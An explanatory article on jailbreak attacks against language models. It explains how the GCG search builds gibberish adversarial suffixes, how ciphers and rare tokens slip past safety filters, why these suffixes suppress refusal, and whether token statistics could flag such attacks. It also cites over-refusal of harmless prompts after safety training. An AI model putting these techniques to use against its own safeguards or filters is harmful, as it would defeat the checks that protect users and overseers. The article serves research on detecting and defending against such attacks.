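# Rare-token and adversarial-suffix attacks on language models, and whether token statistics can detect them

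## What are tokens, refusals and safety filters?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a huge collection of documents, then train it to behave as an assistant, which includes declining requests for help with serious harm. In 2023 researchers showed that appending the right odd-looking string to a harmful request can make a model comply when it would otherwise have declined. Other strings, made of rare or broken-up pieces of text, can get a request past the separate program that screens prompts. Since the strings look so strange, an obvious defence is to flag strange-looking text without trying to work out what the prompt means. Whether that can work depends on what makes each kind of string strange, which in turn depends on how a model splits up text.

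### How text becomes tokens

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Nearly all current tokenizers build that list by byte-pair encoding, a compression method from 1994 that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted to language in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). The procedure starts with single characters. It counts every pair of adjacent units in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new unit, and repeats this for a chosen number of merges.

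Their demonstration uses four words with counts: "low" (5), "lower" (2), "newest" (6) and "widest" (3). The pair e-s occurs nine times and no pair occurs more often, so it merges first. Then "es" joins t to make "est". Next come "lo" and "low", then "ne", "new" and "newest". After ten merges, "low" and "newest" are single tokens, while the rarer "lower" still takes three (low, e, r). This leaves aside a marker that the algorithm puts at the end of each word. The word "lowest" was not in the list, but it can be split into low + est. The method appealed to translators because it can represent words that are not in its fixed vocabulary. Written backwards, "lowest" matches no merge, so "tsewol" stays as six single letters. Removing a letter can also increase the number of tokens. Without its first e, "newest" goes from one token to three (n, w, est).

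Real vocabularies are much larger, from about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 262,000 for Google's Gemma 3. Most now start from bytes, the computer's units of storage, instead of characters, and keep 256 single-byte tokens so that they can encode any text. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) measured average token length across languages. For Qwen3.8, a current Chinese model, the average token covers 4.43 bytes of English web text, 3.47 of computer code and only 1.90 of Amharic, where a single character takes three bytes. MiniCPM5-2B, which has a smaller vocabulary, averages 1.03 bytes per token on Armenian. Short tokens are therefore a sign of text that was scarce when the vocabulary was built, which could be a cipher or an ordinary language such as Armenian.

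### Surprisal, entropy and perplexity

Given the tokens so far, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose that after "The cat sat on the" it gives "mat" 1/2, "floor" 1/4, "sofa" 1/8 and "roof" 1/8. (A real model would spread a little probability over everything else.)

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability p, or −log₂ p in bits. If "mat" has a probability of 1/2 of coming next and "roof" has a probability of 1/8, their surprisals are 1 bit and 3 bits.

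Next-token entropy is the average of these surprisals, weighted by the probabilities: ½×1 + ¼×2 + ⅛×3 + ⅛×3 = 1.75 bits. It measures the uncertainty in the model's prediction before the next token appears, while surprisal measures how unlikely the actual token was. A surprisal of 3 bits is unremarkable when the entropy is also about 3 bits, but more notable when the entropy is close to zero.

Perplexity turns the average surprisal of a whole text back into an ordinary number. If a model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their surprisals are 1, 2 and 3 bits, the average is 2, and the perplexity is 2² = 4. On average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. (With natural logarithms the formula uses e in place of 2 and gives the same result.)

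These numbers depend on the model and tokenizer. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this with models that have learned nothing and treat every token as equally likely. Their average surprisal is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, whatever the text, which is about 15.6 bits for GPT-2's vocabulary and 18 for Gemma 3's. The usual fix, dividing by bytes instead of tokens, does not remove the dependence. So a threshold for "suspiciously improbable" tuned on one model means little on another.

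### Refusal inside the model, filters outside it

Pre-training teaches a model to continue any text, including harmful text. Developers train it to refuse afterwards. In the simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, they train the model further on prompts paired with good answers, including some harmful prompts paired with polite refusals. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, added only 1,000 such refusals to 20,000 ordinary pairs, and two of their three models then refused over 90% of harmful prompts (the third and smallest, over 75%). But the refusal rate for harmless prompts that look similar, such as "How to kill a python process", also rose above 20%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to how training generalises: training on one prompt changes the model's behaviour on other prompts roughly in proportion to their similarity, as measured by how both act on the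 model's parameters. This leaves open how the model responds to a prompt that resembles none of the training examples.

Large developers add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI used to train its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright. For GPT-5 it switched to a reward that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, so a cautious partial answer can do well. An attack on such a model has a less clear-cut refusal to overturn than an attack on the models of 2023. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three open models to refuse in three different ways and found that the training method changed how the models compute a refusal internally. An explanation of why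 a suffix works on one model may therefore not carry over to the next.

A safety filter is a separate classifier that checks the prompt, the answer or both. An early public example is Meta's *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a 7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on part of a set of about 14,000 labelled prompts and responses. It outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories of harm, and the probability of the first word serves as a score. Newer filters are less separate from the model. The system in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2026) first checks the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a conversation, with a probe that takes little compute. It then passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier. The filter's verdict is still distinct from the model's refusal, so either can block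 an answer when the other fails.

Developers can replace a filter without retraining the model behind it. But the filter and the model may have been trained on different data, so a string that one can interpret may be meaningless to the other. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) describes how ciphers exploit this mismatch. The filter doesn't recognise the encoded request, and the model decodes and answers it.

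### Four kinds of unusual input

Discussions of "weird tokens" tend to run together several things that a monitor would have to catch in different ways.

**Under-trained tokens** are vocabulary entries that almost never appeared in the model's training data. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) explain that developers often build the tokenizer from one body of text and train the model on another, so a string common in the first can be almost absent from the second. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a single token in GPT-2's vocabulary. Land and Bartolo confirmed it as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's tokenizer but were trained on different text, and did not confirm it in GPT-2 itself. Such tokens typically made up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary in the models they tested. Rare tokens can still be well trained. In four current models, Zhang and colleagues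 found that only 13 of the 128 byte tokens that encode characters outside plain English text were still at their starting values, and those are the 13 that cannot occur in valid text. The rest looked well trained, though they make up only a fraction of a percent of ordinary training text.

**Fragmentation** happens when a small change in spelling or spacing stops a familiar word from matching its usual token, so the tokenizer splits it into pieces, as with the damaged "newest" above. The pieces are common because they also appear in many other words.

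**Obfuscated text** is text disguised throughout, for instance by shifting each letter along the alphabet, reversing the text, swapping letters for digits or using an encoding such as Base64. Hardly any of the resulting strings were common enough to have their own token. In an example from Zychlinski and Kainan, a 613-character English passage takes 128 tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer, and 294 after each letter is shifted three places.

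A program finds **adversarial suffixes** by trying many changes to a string appended to the request and keeping those that make the model more likely to comply. Most later work builds on one such method, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), from 2023. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) observed in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that, without further constraints, the result is usually gibberish. But it consists largely of words, word endings and punctuation that would each go unnoticed in a normal sentence.

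A monitor can detect an under-trained token, or a text made mostly of short tokens, without considering token order, because both are just as conspicuous after the prompt's tokens are shuffled. It does need token order to detect an adversarial suffix. A shuffled suffix is still gibberish, but so is a shuffled newspaper sentence, so shuffling removes most of the difference between them.

| Input | Where the oddity lies | What a monitor needs |
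|---|---|---|
| Under-trained token | In the single token | A list of such tokens for the model in question |
| Fragmented word | In a short run of common pieces where one longer token is usual | Token lengths over a small stretch, or a model's probabilities |
| Obfuscated text | In the mix: most tokens are short, though each may be common | Only the tokenizer, to compute characters per token |
| Adversarial suffix | Mainly in the order | A model's probabilities, to compute surprisal |

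Real inputs do not always fit into just one of these categories. A suffix found by search can contain an under-trained token, and an attacker can disguise one word of a prompt and leave the rest in plain English.

### Measuring attacks and monitors

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain the harmful answer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes the common way to calculate it: generate up to K answers to each of n harmful requests, count a request as a success if a judge passes at least one of its answers, and divide the successes by n. The result depends heavily on both K and the judge. For example, an attack with a 1% chance of working on each independent try will work at least once in 90 tries with probability 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%.

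A program usually judges whether an attack succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues ran GCG on 50 requests against Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. It succeeded on 90% of them when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted, and on 34% when a language model checked that the answer was specific and convincing. For attacks that translate the request into little-used languages, the two figures across three models were 96.0% and 2.7%, and many of the supposed successes only translated the request back into English. The phrase-matching rule goes back to the paper that introduced GCG, so the high rates in early work deserve some caution. Success rates can mislead even when the same judge scores every system. In a worked example in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), two systems that differ only in how accurately the judge scores their answers come out at 46% and 60%.

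Four measures describe how well a monitor detects attacks. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts are attacks, and a monitor flags 90 of them along with 45 of the 900 ordinary prompts. Its recall, the share of attacks it catches, is 90%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary prompts it flags, is 5%. Its precision, the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, is 90 out of 135, or 67%. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), which here is 0.77.

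F1 changes with the proportion of attacks in the test, even if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same. If only one prompt in a thousand is an attack, the same monitor has a precision below 2% and an F1 of about 0.03. Most traffic to a public chatbot is presumably harmless, so the false-alarm rate is often the first number to check. Anthropic reports that its 2026 filter refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real use.

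All these figures depend on where the operator sets the monitor's threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not, because the curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt. If two attacks score 9 and 4 and two ordinary prompts score 5 and 1, the attack scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. A monitor with a high AUROC can still catch few attacks at the very low false-alarm rates that a busy service would need.

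Results also depend on how much access the attacker has. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, separates white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the system, from attacks by someone who can only send inputs and see the outputs. An attacker who has the model's weights, the numbers set by training, can calculate how each change to a prompt would shift the answer, and GCG relies on that calculation. An attacker who sees only outputs has to use trial and error or hope that a suffix found on an open model also works on the closed one. Jain and colleagues argue for judging defences mainly in a "gray-box" setting, where the attacker has access to neither the model's parameters nor key parts of the defence, because anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. Defenders can lack access too. A surprisal monitor needs token probabilities, which a company renting a closed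 model may not receive, though it can compute them with a small open model of its own.

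## How were adversarial suffixes found?

Adversarial suffixes grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a neural network make mistakes. By 2023 researchers had studied these for about a decade, mostly with images. Text is harder to attack. GCG, the method behind most adversarial suffixes, was the first search method that reliably worked on text models trained to refuse.

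### Why text was harder to attack than images

A network receives an image as a grid of brightness values. The attacker chooses a loss, a number that falls as the network's output gets closer to what the attacker wants. They then compute its gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel changes. They shift every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat. Each step produces a valid image, so many small steps can add up to a large effect.

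An attacker can't adjust a token slightly, the way they could adjust a pixel's brightness. The model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. But a user can only type tokens that are in the vocabulary, and there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". The attacker therefore has to swap one token for another, while a gradient is only reliable for small changes. The attacker also can't try every combination, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion different three-token strings.

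### From single letters to whole prompts

In *HotFlip* (2017), Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues used the gradient as a rough guide to which characters to change. They attacked a program that reads news stories character by character and sorts them into four categories. With one gradient calculation, they could estimate how much each possible character replacement would increase the program's error. Changing "mood" to "mooP" was enough to make the program move a story about Soweto from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence. On average, they had to change about 4% of a story's characters to fool the program. Human readers' median accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 85.7% on the altered stories.

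Replacing a whole word can change what a text means. If "good" becomes "bad" in a film review, a program that then classifies the review differently has made no mistake. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech. Under these rules they found 41 successful examples, or 2% of the test sentences that the program had originally classified correctly.

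Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, got much further by leaving the original text alone and adding a few tokens that did not have to mean anything. They looked for tokens that would cause the same error on any input, by averaging the loss over a batch of inputs and swapping tokens to reduce the average. Three added words cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. In a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, adding the single word "nobody" caused 99.43% of the pairs where it does follow to be labelled contradictions. Wallace and colleagues linked such words to known biases in the training data, which suggests that one string can work on any input because the model has learned a shortcut that it applies everywhere. They also saw early signs of transfer, where a string made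 for one model works on another. A string that made the smallest version of GPT-2 produce racist text did the same to a version three times the size.

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) took the next step in *AutoPrompt*, while studying what language models learn in pre-training rather than trying to attack them. They searched for extra tokens that would help a model fill in a blank correctly. Their program used the gradient to shortlist replacements for one token, ran the model on each, and kept the best. With the resulting prompt, the 2019 model RoBERTa classified the sentiment of film reviews with 91% accuracy, against 85% with a prompt written by hand. The best prompt contained five unrelated words, one misspelt. Gibberish therefore also appears when the goal is a correct answer, so it isn't a result of malicious intent.

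In mid-2023, it was still unclear whether such searches could overcome safety training. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tried two of them. The stronger one made GPT-2, which has no safety training, produce chosen toxic words in 84% of trials, but it succeeded in only 8% of trials with the chatbot Vicuna. The researchers then built test cases in which they knew from brute force that a working string existed, and the searches still failed to find it. Altering the picture worked easily against models that accept pictures as well as text. They concluded that the text searches were too weak to distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one.

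More recent evidence also points to the search as the obstacle. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a test with a harmless goal, making a model answer in German. Suffixes made of "soft" tokens, whose embeddings may take any value, worked on 97% of 30 prompts with the small open model Gemma-2-2B and on 93% with Qwen3-1.7B, better than suffixes made of real tokens. Nobody can type a soft token into a chatbot, but the result suggests that attackers are limited more by having to use real tokens than by a shortage of inputs that would work.

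### The target: an affirmative opening

Later in 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues, including Carlini and Nasr, introduced GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They first decided what the search should aim for.

Zou and colleagues looked for suffixes that would make a model begin its answer with an affirmative phrase repeating the request, such as "Sure, here is how to bake a cake". Carlini and colleagues had already observed that a model that starts with harmful output usually continues it, for reasons related to how refusal training works. A complete harmful answer would be a harder target, because a request has many possible answers and any one wording may be very improbable even from a model that complies. It would also fit only one request.

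The target repeats the request because a suffix could otherwise succeed by changing the subject. If the target were just "Sure", a suffix like "never mind, tell me a joke" would make that a likely first word, but the model would then tell a joke instead of answering the original request.

The loss is the surprisal of this opening:

loss = −log₂ p(opening | request + suffix)

The probability of the opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the loss is the sum of their surprisals. An opening whose three tokens have surprisals of 1, 2 and 3 bits has a loss of 6 bits, or a probability of 1/64. A loss of zero would mean the model is certain to produce the opening.

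The opening words are only a proxy for what the attacker wants, since a model can begin with "Sure, here is" and then produce nothing useful. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judging answers by their opening words greatly overstates success compared with having GPT-4o judge them. This probably explains at least part of the gap that Nguyen, Menon and colleagues found between two ways of judging GCG on Vicuna-7B.

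### A toy search

Suppose the request is "Name a fruit." and the model nearly always answers "apple". The search must find a three-token suffix that makes the model answer "plum". In this small example, each token in the suffix must be "the", "purple", "jam", "seven" or "door". The suffix starts as "the the the". With it, the model gives "plum" a probability of 1/64, so the loss is 6 bits.

There are twelve possible single swaps, because each of the three positions can take four other tokens. The search first estimates the effect of all twelve from one gradient calculation. The estimate for a swap is

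change in loss ≈ gradient · (new embedding − old embedding)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up. Say that embeddings have two numbers, "the" is (1, 0), "jam" is (0, 1), and the gradient at the second position is (2, −1). Putting "jam" there changes the embedding by (−1, 1), so the estimated change is −1×2 + 1×(−1) = −3. The loss should fall from 6 bits to 3.

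That estimate treats a jump as if it were a small step, so it may be badly wrong. The search therefore uses the estimates only to make a shortlist for each position. It then picks a random sample from the shortlists and runs the model on each candidate to get the exact loss:

| Suffix after the swap | Estimated loss | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|
| purple the the | 4.5 bits | 5 bits |
| the jam the | 3 bits | 5.5 bits |
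| the the jam | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| the the seven | 5 bits | 6.5 bits |

The swap with the best estimate barely raises the probability of "plum", and one of the others lowers it. The search keeps "the the jam", which raises the probability to 1/16.

The search then repeats from the new suffix, computing a new gradient because each token's effect depends on its neighbours. The second round might give "purple the jam" at 2 bits and the third "purple seven jam" at 1 bit, which means "plum" now has a probability of 1/2. "Purple" and "jam" have some connection with plums, but "seven" has none that a person would notice. It was chosen because it lowered the loss, which is the search's only criterion.

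A real search follows the same steps as the toy, with a longer suffix, a full vocabulary and a target of several tokens. It also has a problem that the toy leaves out. The search chooses tokens, but the attacker has to send text, which the tokenizer may split differently. For example, with the small vocabulary built from "low", "lower", "newest" and "widest", a search might choose the token "new" followed by "est". The tokenizer would turn that text into the single token "newest", so the model would not receive the sequence the search chose. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) had to make their version of GCG reject such candidates.

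### The one change from AutoPrompt

AutoPrompt already used nearly all of this method: the gradient estimate, the shortlist and the exact check. But AutoPrompt chooses a position first and then looks for the best token to put there, while GCG considers swaps at every position in each round. In the toy search, if AutoPrompt had chosen the second position and "jam" was the best token it found there, the first round would have ended at 5.5 bits instead of 4, for the same number of model runs.

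This change, which Zou and colleagues call seemingly minor, made a surprisingly large difference. They tested whether each method could make Vicuna-7B output 100 given harmful strings word for word, using the same number of exact checks per round for both. GCG succeeded with 88 strings and AutoPrompt with 25. On Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had more thorough safety training, GCG succeeded 57% of the time and AutoPrompt 3%. Two other methods, which optimise continuous values and convert them into tokens, never succeeded on either model.

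Getting a model to produce an exact string is unusually hard, though. When the goal was only to get some compliant answer to a request, AutoPrompt succeeded 95% of the time on Vicuna and GCG 99%. So a method from 2020 could already break Vicuna, at least when the target was an affirmative opening. GCG's better search mattered more on Llama 2, and most of all when a single suffix had to work for many requests.

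### One suffix for many requests and models

Zou and colleagues found such a suffix by applying the idea behind the 2019 triggers. They added up the losses for 25 harmful requests, each with its own affirmative opening, and searched for one suffix that lowered the total. A token swap that helps with one request but hurts with the others scores badly on this total, so the search favours tokens that work whatever the topic. When they tried the suffix on 100 other requests, it worked on 98% of them with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 35% for AutoPrompt's suffix on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

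Zou and colleagues extended the sum to several models in the same way, using two sizes of Vicuna and, in one run, two of Guanaco, another open chatbot. Because these models share a tokenizer, the search can add up their gradients token by token. A suffix that has to work on all of them can't rely on the quirks of one, so they hoped it would also work on models whose weights they did not have.

To a surprising extent, it did. The paper's introduction gives success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. The detailed results for 388 requests are more mixed:

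| Model in 2023 | No suffix | Best single suffix | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The headline figures come from the last column, which counts a request as a success if any of the suffixes worked. For PaLM-2, Zou and colleagues also allowed eight answers per attempt. The middle column better shows what one string could do, and its rates are still far above those without a suffix, except for Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models did badly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. If so, a suffix made for Vicuna was in effect made for a rough copy of GPT-3.5, and there was less reason to expect it to work as well on unrelated models.

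### What later tests found

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the experiment on 13 open models. They used a more varied set of requests and used Llama Guard to judge the answers instead of looking for refusal phrases, as earlier work had. They also measured the gain over sending the same request with no suffix. On Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and one of the Starling models, suffixes made with the 2023 recipe gave an average gain of zero. Suffixes did not even transfer between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The researchers reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4, which OpenAI may have patched in the meantime.

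Their results depended mainly on the type of safety training. Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling had gone through preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers. Vicuna and several others had only learned to imitate good answers. They refused harmful requests when asked directly, but GCG found working suffixes for them faster, and those suffixes also worked on requests from other collections. This suggests that the 2023 results were partly specific to Vicuna and related models. Meade and colleagues add that there may be better suffixes that GCG doesn't reliably find.

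Training can't be the whole explanation, because Zou and colleagues had reported a high success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat too. GCG picks its candidates at random, and its results vary widely between implementations. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) reports that published rates for this model range from 23.7% to 88%, and the paper's own implementation of GCG did hardly better than no attack on Gemma and Llama-3.1.

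Reports on Gemma-2-2B also disagree. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) report that GCG was "ineffective" on it and on Llama-3.1-8B, and that they switched to suffixes from another source. But *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes 1,200 GCG suffixes made on Gemma-2-2B, most of which worked on requests other than their own. The results can be partly reconciled, because the second study counted a suffix as general if it worked on as little as 2% of the requests, and its suffixes varied widely in strength. A handful of suffixes may well include none that work, even if the best of a thousand are strong. The second result is more relevant to a defender because an attacker needs only one good suffix.

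Larger models seem to be harder to attack. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* reports that success falls as model size increases, and in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) a related method had a negligible effect on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. It isn't clear whether this is because larger models refuse more robustly or because the search gets harder. Mitra's *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) makes a broader comparison on seven newer models, but it can't help settle this because Mitra announced in November 2026 that errors in the evaluation code leave its empirical results unsupported.

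In June 2026, Hofer and colleagues reported the most recent test of transfer to a closed model. They studied prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. They used GCG to find strings to put around the hidden instruction, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the action, such as sending the email. Strings made on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5.

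This result isn't directly comparable with those from 2023, because GPT-5 dates from 2025 and following a planted instruction is different from answering a request that the model was trained to refuse. But both involve transfer from small open models to a closed one, and this time it failed. Hofer and colleagues attribute part of GCG's weakness to its search, which was unstable with a reasonable amount of compute. Even on the small open model Qwen3-4B, where GCG could use the weights, it succeeded in only 24.1% of cases, while injections that another language model wrote in ordinary English succeeded in 45.2%. The ordinary-English injections also worked on GPT-5 in about 5% of cases.

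### What predicts transfer

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) investigated what transfer depends on in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. On each of four open models, they made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, giving 990,000 request-suffix pairs per model.

A suffix made for one request, such as a question about hacking, was only slightly more likely to work on other requests with a similar meaning. Similarity accounted for less than 5% of the variation in success on every model. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

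A model's internal activations provided a much better predictor. Researchers subtract the average activations over harmless requests from the average over harmful ones to get the refusal direction, so called because moving the activations along it makes the model more likely to refuse. Ball and colleagues measured how far each suffix pushed the activations the opposite way. When they analyzed several factors together, this push was the strongest predictor on three of the four models. On Vicuna, it mattered more how strongly the request itself pointed in the refusal direction without a suffix.

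These are correlations, so the researchers also ran an experiment on Llama-3.2-1B. They changed the search to reward a larger push, and the success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at best. This modest increase fits the explanation. Ordinary GCG suffixes, with their 1.4% success rate, rarely work on this model even though it is small.

Suffixes made on Llama-3.2-1B worked better on Qwen-2.5-3B, which is easier to attack, than suffixes made on Qwen worked on Llama. This is plausibly because a suffix strong enough for the harder model is more than strong enough for the easier one. It may also partly explain why strings made on small open models failed on GPT-5.

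Searching for longer does not necessarily help either. Zou and colleagues found that transfer to closed models improved during the first half of the search and then got worse, even though the loss on the open models kept falling. They took this as a sign that the suffix was overfitting to the models it was made on. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports a similar pattern across requests. In its small sample of 15 suffixes from five models, the least optimised suffixes worked on 71.3% of other requests, compared with 46.3% for those with a low loss.

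### Why the suffixes are gibberish

GCG raises the probability of the opening given the suffix, but its loss does not include the probability of the suffix given the request.

Suppose that, in the toy search, the model assigns each token of "purple seven jam" a probability of 1/16,384 after "Name a fruit." Each token then has a surprisal of 14 bits, and the suffix has a perplexity of 16,384. A natural continuation such as "Any will do" might have 3 bits per token and a perplexity of 8. But if it leaves the probability of "plum" at 1/64, its loss is 6 bits. The search will select "purple seven jam", which has a loss of 1 bit, because it compares suffixes by loss and ignores fluency.

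A search with this loss is very unlikely to produce a fluent suffix, because only a tiny fraction of token strings are readable sentences and the search picks each token for its effect on the answer, not its fit with neighbouring tokens. The same model that assigns a high probability to "Sure" therefore assigns a very low probability to the suffix tokens just before it, which a monitor could detect.

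Token statistics may be able to detect these suffixes only because attackers have left the suffix's own probability out of the loss. Attackers can penalise improbable suffixes during the search, but then they have fewer strings to choose from. Ebrahimi and colleagues set a much stricter limit by requiring that the sentence keep its meaning, and they found only 41 examples.

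## Why does a suffix override a refusal?

GCG searches for a suffix that makes an affirmative opening likely. The main explanation for why this works has two parts. Safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so a model that has begun with "Sure, here is" usually goes on to give the harmful answer. And a short string of gibberish can outweigh the plainly worded request beside it because it controls the positions in the prompt where the model determines those first tokens.

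### The first few words of an answer

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue, the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma-7B without safety training, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. These models had already learned from ordinary text that a writer who begins by declining rarely goes on to help.

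Safety training can therefore take a shortcut. It only has to make a refusing opening likely, and what the model learned in pre-training does the rest. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

p(harmful answer) = p(opening) × p(rest | opening)

Suppose that before safety training, a model starts its reply to a harmful request with a compliant opening with probability 0.5, and completes the harmful answer after such an opening with probability 0.9. The overall probability of a harmful answer is then 0.45. If training cuts the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the product falls to 0.0009 and the model looks safe in almost any ordinary test. But if something else produces the opening, the model still completes the harmful answer nine times out of ten.

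Qi and colleagues use the term "shallow safety alignment" for safety training that mainly changes a model's first few output tokens, and they found signs of it in both Llama 2 and Gemma. They ran versions of each model with and without alignment training over the same harmful answers and compared their predictions token by token. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. The usual training methods do little to correct this. People who write example answers don't write ones that start helping with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the middle of a harmful answer, so the scoring system has nothing there to penalise.

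To test the explanation, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests, with sample answers that often began harmfully and then broke off into a refusal. GCG's success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the 330 requests, and from 65.6% to 19.0% on the requests from the original GCG paper. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the success rate fell by a much larger proportion, from 42.1% to 2.8%. If suffixes worked only by getting the model to begin a harmful answer, we would expect both attacks' success rates to fall by about the same proportion. GCG's fell less, so suffixes probably do something else as well.

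Whether a model refuses also depends on more than the first word of its answer. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) started the answers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with "Sure, here is". This cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Kwon then added a signal for harmfulness to the model's activations while it was answering. Adding the signal over roughly the first ten tokens brought refusals back to 42%, as much as adding it throughout the answer. Adding it only at the very start brought them back to 9%, and adding it over the second half, even at double strength, brought them back to 6%.

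Kwon repeated part of the work on the version of the model without safety training, which had no trained refusal for the supplied opening to suppress. When Kwon stopped the early answer tokens from drawing on that opening, harmful content fell from 64% to 25%. The opening therefore seems to work mainly as any opening does, because a language model continues a text the way it began.

### The refusal direction

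A suffix can't write the opening itself. It has to change the model's internal state so that the model produces the opening.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in the model's internal state controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters. Erasing this direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

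Suppose activations consist of only two numbers, which average (5, 2) over harmful requests and (1, 2) over harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference between these averages, (4, 0). A harmful request with activations (4, 3) has a score of 4×4 + 3×0 = 16, the dot product of its activations with the refusal direction. If a suffix changes the activations to (1.5, 4), the score drops to 6.

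That drop of 10 is the push that Ball and colleagues linked to success on other requests. On all four of their models, the three most successful suffixes greatly reduced the activations' similarity to the refusal direction, and the three least successful hardly changed it. The second number in the example also rose, from 3 to 4, a movement at right angles to the refusal direction. In their combined analysis, more of this sideways movement was associated with more success on two of the models and less on the other two. In these measurements, successful suffixes had little in common besides the push against refusal.

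Arditi and colleagues had earlier examined a single suffix on a model with 1.8 billion parameters. It suppressed the refusal direction and drew the model's attention away from the request. Ball and colleagues studied 10,000 suffixes per model, which gives much stronger evidence that suffixes suppress the refusal direction.

The single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, vague requests, and requests the model lacks the ability to fulfil. Each kind has its own direction, and the safety-related directions resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. But pushing a model along any of them has much the same effect, apparently because they share core features, so the single direction is still a reasonable summary for explaining suffixes.

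### Where the decision forms

A chat program wraps each message in a template before the model reads it. The template adds a few special tokens after the user's text to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. These tokens have no meaning of their own, but they are the last thing the model processes before it answers.

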